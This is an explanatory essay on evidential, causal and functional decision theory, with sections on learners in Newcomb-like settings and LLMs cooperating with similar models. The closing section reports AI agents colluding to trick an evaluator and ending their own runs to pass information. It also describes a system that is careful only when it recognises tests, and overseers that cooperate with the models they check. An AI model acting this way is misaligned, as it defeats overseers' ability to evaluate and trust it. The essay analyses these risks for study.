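The tickle defence of EDT holds that the lesion has to influence people somehow, for example through a craving. Someone who notices the craving has already learned what it reveals about the lesion, so choosing to smoke gives them no further evidence of it. In a mechanised graph, the lesion affects the craving, and the craving is an observation with an information edge into D. The lesion doesn't affect D̃, so conditioning on a rule of smoking doesn't change the probability of cancer, and updateless EDT recommends smoking too. Updateless EDT and FDT disagree only if the lesion changes the decision rule.

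Yudkowsky and Soares also regard the smoking lesion problem as badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everybody followed EDT and refrained from smoking, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion, so the agent's belief that it is would be false.

According to the tickle defence, an EDT agent that knows its own decision rule learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, so it should take both boxes. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, on an adequate model of deliberation, the defence succeeds in Newcomb's problem, which would make EDT agree with CDT. Demski says that EDT one-boxes if the predictor can foresee the agent's act better than the agent can, and otherwise learns to take both boxes. The "one-box" in EDT's row of the table therefore assumes an agent with limited knowledge of itself.

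### Blackmail with good news

Self-knowledge doesn't help EDT in another problem, XOR blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends this message only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both, and the message explains all this.

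An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. But paying doesn't prevent scandals, as the expected losses of the two rules show:

| Rule on receiving the message | If there is a scandal (0.4%) | If there is no scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
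| Pay | No message, loses $150 million | Message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Updateless EDT compares the entries in the last column and refuses, as do CDT and FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateful FDT would also differ from EDT here, because a scandal doesn't logically depend on the agent's decision. This kind of blackmail is therefore an argument against conditioning on the message, but not against using updateless EDT in place of FDT.

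Isaacs and Levinstein give a case against EDT that doesn't involve a predictor. John's captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, a light shows the result with 90% accuracy, red for torture and green for release. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it shows red from then on. His captors erase his memory after each round. John knows that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red. A red light means a 90% chance of torture if he isn't the type to pay, but a lower chance if he is, because the light may be red only because he rigged it earlier. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, although paying only makes the light less informative. The argument relies on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in. Updateless EDT avoids the mistake, since the chance of torture is one half whether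 his rule is to pay or not to pay on red, and paying only costs him money.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of learning agents that returns to conditioning on acts. These agents predict their own behaviour together with their environment's. An agent that has noticed its similarity to others can treat its own act as evidence about theirs, and so cooperate with a twin without any theory of logical causation. In MacDermott and colleagues' classification this is a form of EDT, so such an agent may still be open to blackmail in which paying would be good news, unless it also becomes updateless.

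### What functional decision theory originally meant

MacDermott and colleagues' formula for FDT isn't quite the original one. They have the agent choose a whole decision rule, while Yudkowsky and Soares have it choose only the rule's output for the current observation. In their formula, the agent picks the act a that maximises

E[U | do(output on the current observation = a)].

This is still updateless in effect, because the observation determines which part of the rule the agent sets but doesn't change what the agent believes about the world. Suppose a player sees a full box, and let q be the probability that the player would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. One-boxing on the full box is worth $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q. One-boxing is better for every q, so the player doesn't need to decide first what to do on seeing an empty box.

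Choosing a whole policy rather than a single response can matter when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win only if they choose different boxes. An agent choosing a whole policy can pick "left on 1, right on 2". An agent choosing only its response to 1 also has to guess how it would respond to 2. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer the whole-policy version, but use the simpler one because it gives the same results in their paper.

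Isaacs and Levinstein similarly describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent considers what is downstream of its decision procedure instead of its act, and it counts influences that aren't causal.

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, draws three distinctions instead of two. A theory can be evidential or causal, it can be updateful or updateless, and the agent can regard itself as a physical object or as an algorithm that may run in many places, which gives eight combinations. MacDermott and colleagues drop the third distinction for evidential theories, because evidence about what one instance does is also evidence about what similar instances do. For causal theories, they treat it as a choice between two notions of causation. This leaves six combinations.

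Garrabrant considers the third distinction the core of FDT. Bensinger says the 2017 paper was meant to commit FDT to the algorithmic view and to updatelessness, while leaving open whether agents should condition or intervene. If so, updateless EDT with an algorithmic view is a version of FDT rather than a substitute for it. Garrabrant partly believes this version is correct for an ideal reasoner, but warns that a real agent that pretends to be ideal can make catastrophic mistakes.

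Academic philosophers have been slow to accept FDT. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recommended major revisions, and the journal then rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains his recommendation and says he also thinks the theory is wrong. The Journal of Philosophy did publish a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Levinstein and Soares (2020).

### Measuring which theory does better

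Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) seems to be the most direct published reply to MacDermott and colleagues. He compares their decision-rule variable to a variable in his own model that represents which theory an agent follows. He criticises them for not writing structural equations for the decision-rule variable and for not separating what an agent believes from what is true. An agent with false beliefs can do badly under any theory, so results from real agents may reflect their beliefs more than their theories.

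Sjölander also complains that philosophers say one theory beats another without defining success. He proposes judging a theory by the average utility people would get if a policymaker made everybody follow it, for example through education. CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. This result applies to his version of the smoking lesion.

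In Newcomb's problem the second condition can fail, because the theory a player follows may affect the prediction directly. Let Δ be the amount by which switching players from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Assume also that CDT players take both boxes and EDT players take one. CDT then earns more on average exactly when

Δ < $1,000/$1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor reads the player's rule with 99% accuracy, the mechanised graph has an edge D̃ → P̃, Δ = 0.98, and EDT earns $979,000 more than CDT. The edge is absent if the predictor uses only age, sex and education. Δ is then 0, and CDT earns $1,000 more.

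A causal theorist can accept all of these figures and still take both boxes. Sjölander's measure evaluates an intervention on how people decide, and even CDT favours becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. The measure suits someone choosing how to train an AI system, but a player already facing the boxes can deny that it applies to them.

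## Agents that influence outcomes through their decision rule

In Newcomb's problem, the player's act and decision rule both affect the payoff. Kenton and colleagues describe a two-agent game in which one agent affects its own payoff through its decision rule but not through its act. Their procedure for finding agents misses this agent.

### A payoff that the act can't affect

The two agents, A and B, each make one decision without seeing the other's. A's act affects only B's utility, while B's act affects both utilities. Suppose A is an AI system that does each day's work carefully or carelessly, and B is the company that sets the system's computing budget every morning. A large budget is worth 1 to the system and a small one is worth 0. The company gains 3 from a large budget if the work is careful and loses 1 if it is careless. A small budget is worth 0 to the company either way.

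If the system is careful with probability r, a large budget is worth 3r − (1 − r) = 4r − 1 to the company, so the company should grant one when r is above 1/4. Being careful today can't increase today's budget, because the company has already set it. But a system that is careful often enough gets a large budget through the path

Ã → B̃ → B → U_A.

The company's budgeting rule B̃ adapts to the system's working habits Ã, the rule determines the budget B, and the budget determines the system's utility U_A.

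The discovery procedure assumes that each agent compares its own rules while everyone else's stay fixed. With B̃ fixed, every value of r gives the system the same utility, so the system picks the rule that comes first in its fixed tie-breaking order and keeps it whatever the experimenter changes. No mechanism edges enter Ã, so the procedure labels A and U_A as chance variables and finds only one agent, the company. Kenton and colleagues think that the mechanised graph is accurate here and that the mistake comes from converting it into an ordinary diagram.

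If "always careless" comes first in the order, the system gets a small budget every day. A system that took the whole path into account would choose r above 1/4 and get a large budget. The procedure could miss this system too. To test whether the system responds to a change in its utility, the experimenter holds the company's rule fixed. A system that learns the rule is fixed has no reason to change its habits. If the experimenter let the company keep adapting and made the system prefer small budgets, the system would become careless.

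Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility through their decision rule and how to generalise the labelling algorithm to find them.

### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) answers part of the first question. It studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In the environments it considers, the outcome can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action.

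One example is a self-driving car. If the car picks a careful or aggressive style at random each day, other drivers don't know which to expect, and careful driving looks better than aggressive driving because it causes fewer accidents. But if a company deploys many cars that are always careful, drivers learn this and may cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

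Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing for every p, so a learner that compares actions shifts towards two-boxing. If it settles on always two-boxing, it earns 5.

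Bell and colleagues explain this with an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy π is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action, given that the environment has responded to π:

if π(a | s) > 0, then a ∈ argmax over a′ of q_π(a′ | s).

Here q_π(a | s) is the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and then following π. They prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes an action it rates highest, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In simple settings, the estimates of Q-learning and Sarsa become accurate if the learner keeps trying every action.

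The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to always two-box. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so such a learner could get stuck on one-boxing.

In the budget example, careful and careless work always earn the system the same amount, so every policy is ratifiable and the theorem yields no prediction. If careful work took even a little more effort, only "always careless" would be ratifiable.

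Comparing actions can also lead to the best policy. In one version of the Damascus problem, Death knows the man's probability of fleeing to Aleppo but can't foresee the result of his random draw. Avoiding Death is worth 10, meeting him in Aleppo 5 and meeting him in Damascus 0. Fleeing with probability 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, and it earns 6.67 on average. Simulated learners reliably found this policy if they chose actions at random with a bias towards the better ones and reduced the randomness slowly enough.

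Other learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may not reach it. In one game, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses moves with the same probabilities as the learner. It scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, and no policy has a higher average score. But paper looks better against an opponent that always plays rock, and when the learner switches to paper, so does the opponent. Simulated learners kept moving through the three moves in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that learners never converge in this game, and prove that they don't in a different game with three actions.

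### Training methods that reward influence through the policy

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, to future work. We can see what a basic one would do in their Newcomb problem by splitting the slope of the average reward into two parts:

d/dp (5 + 5p) = −5 + 10.

The −5 is the effect of one-boxing more often while the predictions stay the same, and the 10 is the effect of the policy on the predictions. A basic policy-gradient method makes an action more likely when it earns more than the alternative under the current policy. It therefore estimates only the −5 and learns to two-box.

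Evolution strategies compare whole policies, so they measure the whole slope, including the effect of the predictor's response, and can learn to one-box. The same applies to a company that tries several versions of a system and keeps the one that earns the most. In the budget example, this selection would favour versions that are careful more than a quarter of the time, even though no single careful act increases earnings. This works only if the predictor responds to each version separately. If it responds only to the average of all the versions, a version that two-boxes keeps the extra reward while the resulting loss is shared with the others.

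According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies usually found that learners that assign values to whole policies settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Developers could also train a network to predict a policy's total reward from the policy itself. This would avoid the problem in principle, but Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests a learner that does so on small one-step problems.

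Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, where the score is the overseer's estimate of expected utility. Such an agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. For example, suppose the overseer in Newcomb's problem sees only the agent's act and scores it by EDT. One-boxing gets the higher score, so an agent that follows CDT will one-box to get it.

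### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

Language models can also learn about these problems from text. The post *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* reports an informal test in which every model chose one box. A commenter noted that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on the forum LessWrong, which suggests that they had partly learned the answer there.

A larger test, the University of Latvia thesis *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 new problems. On average, 84% of responses supported evidential decision theory (EDT). The models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about causal decision theory (CDT), so some of this preference may reflect a poor understanding of CDT.

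DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a model's understanding of decision theory separately from its preferences. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. Guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that an answer to an attitude question can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither, so a model's rates of agreement with the two theories needn't add up to 100%.

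Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the questions that have a correct answer. The best models therefore understand these problems well, including those that involve copies of themselves. But a model that recommends one-boxing in a quiz may not act on the same reasoning in a task.

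### Playing against a similar model

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their co-player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and asked them to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each model made ten choices at each similarity level. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
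|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, which it reaches between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest. They mentioned their own payoff in every condition and rarely mentioned the players' total welfare. As similarity rose, they argued more often that a similar player would make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100% similarity, as CDT does.

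How likely the other player must be to match for cooperation to be better depends on what that player does when it doesn't match. In the earlier dilemma between twins, mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection 1, and cooperating alone 0. If the other player matches with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when b is above 1/2. If a player that doesn't match always does the opposite, the threshold is 3/4, as before. Most models that did this calculation assumed that the other player would otherwise defect.

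Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. In a similarity equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy, given that each other player makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps the old strategy. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. At b = 1 it is the best strategy for everyone to share. They prove that the most a player can lose relative to that best shared strategy is

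(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) × the range of the player's payoffs,

where n is the number of players. With b = 0.9, this limit is 10% of the range for two players and 61% for ten. In their experiments too, cooperation based on similarity was much harder with more than two players.

The choice of benchmark used to calculate the score made little difference, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high and cooperated more reliably.

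### Programs that read each other's code

In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how this can make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma. The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither gains by switching to another program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. However, CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically but has different variable names.

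DupocBot is less strict. It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two DupocBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, which creates a cycle with two consistent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they will cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. Roughly, a proof that they cooperate would make both cooperate, and the theorem shows that this is enough for such a proof to exist.

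The outcome depends on what each program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must be the one that defects.

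Real systems rarely have access to each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information. They prove that reading gives no strategic advantage if each player can always replace its program with one that takes any chosen action but looks the same to the other player. The stable outcomes without randomness are then exactly those of the original game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In the budget example, the company's rule can't reward careful work if the system can become careless without changing anything the company sees. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency meant that equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and simulated evolution also produced more of it.

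Language models can read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled all the names in the code.

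They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, over ten rounds of rewriting. Before each rewrite, a copy could see its opponent's last program and the results so far. Some copies were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Only the copies told to deceive when it helped used feints often, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The programs themselves read less of the opponent's code after the first round, because the copies increasingly adapted between rounds instead.

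These models had an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, since an opponent could punish them in later rounds. In simulated evolution, both the honest and the deceptive types were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a coin-collecting grid game, the models that simply maximised their score took over the population.

### The agent's own model of its policy

A modeller draws a mechanised graph from outside the situation, which the agent may model differently. MacDermott and colleagues draw their graphs from the point of view of one agent. Unlike influence diagrams, these graphs include the agent's beliefs about its own decision. In their dilemma between twins, the agent can learn what its policy does only by deciding, whereas a modeller could learn this in advance by running a copy.

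The two models can also have different edges:

| Agent | Modeller's graph | Agent's own model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based learner in Newcomb's problem | The policy affects the prediction | Reward depends only on the action | Moves towards two-boxing |
| Functional decision theorist facing a twin | Shared source code affects both policies | Its policy determines its twin's | Cooperates |
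| Language model given a random similarity score | The score carries no information | Its choice is evidence about the other player's | May cooperate with a player who defects |

To predict what an agent will do, a modeller therefore needs to know the agent's own model and how the agent uses it. Jørgensen and colleagues note that assumptions other than best response may be more relevant for AI agents that face copies of themselves or can read each other's parameters.

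Training could also encourage agents to model their own policies. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) considers environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. The paper argues that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and proposes using the agent's performance to measure self-reflection.

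### Overseers that cooperate with the systems they check

Cooperation between AI systems is collusion when the systems are meant to police each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of 2026 incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

They suggest that developers should control how much the systems can learn about each other. Kundu and colleagues' results partly support this, since most of their models defected when nobody mentioned similarity. But models that read each other's reasoning judged themselves to be very similar, so hiding the other system's name may not be enough if the systems can read each other's reasoning, and using a different model as the overseer may not remove the problem either.

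Influence through a decision rule can also be useful. A system that optimises for a large budget, and predicts that the company will respond to its general habits, has an incentive to be careful even when nobody checks today's work. This incentive disappears if the system can recognise the company's tests and be careful only in those.

The standard test for instrumental control incentives can miss this kind of influence. The budget example has no directed path from the system's act to its utility, so a modeller would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its budget. That conclusion is correct if the agent compares acts by their causal effects, but wrong if it compares whole policies. The modeller can fix this by making the choice of policy the decision node, which adds a directed path from the policy through the budget to the system's utility.

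This solution doesn't work for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's choice, because only a common cause links the two choices in the physical graph. A test for such agents would have to include every open path from the decision to the utility, whatever the direction of its arrows.
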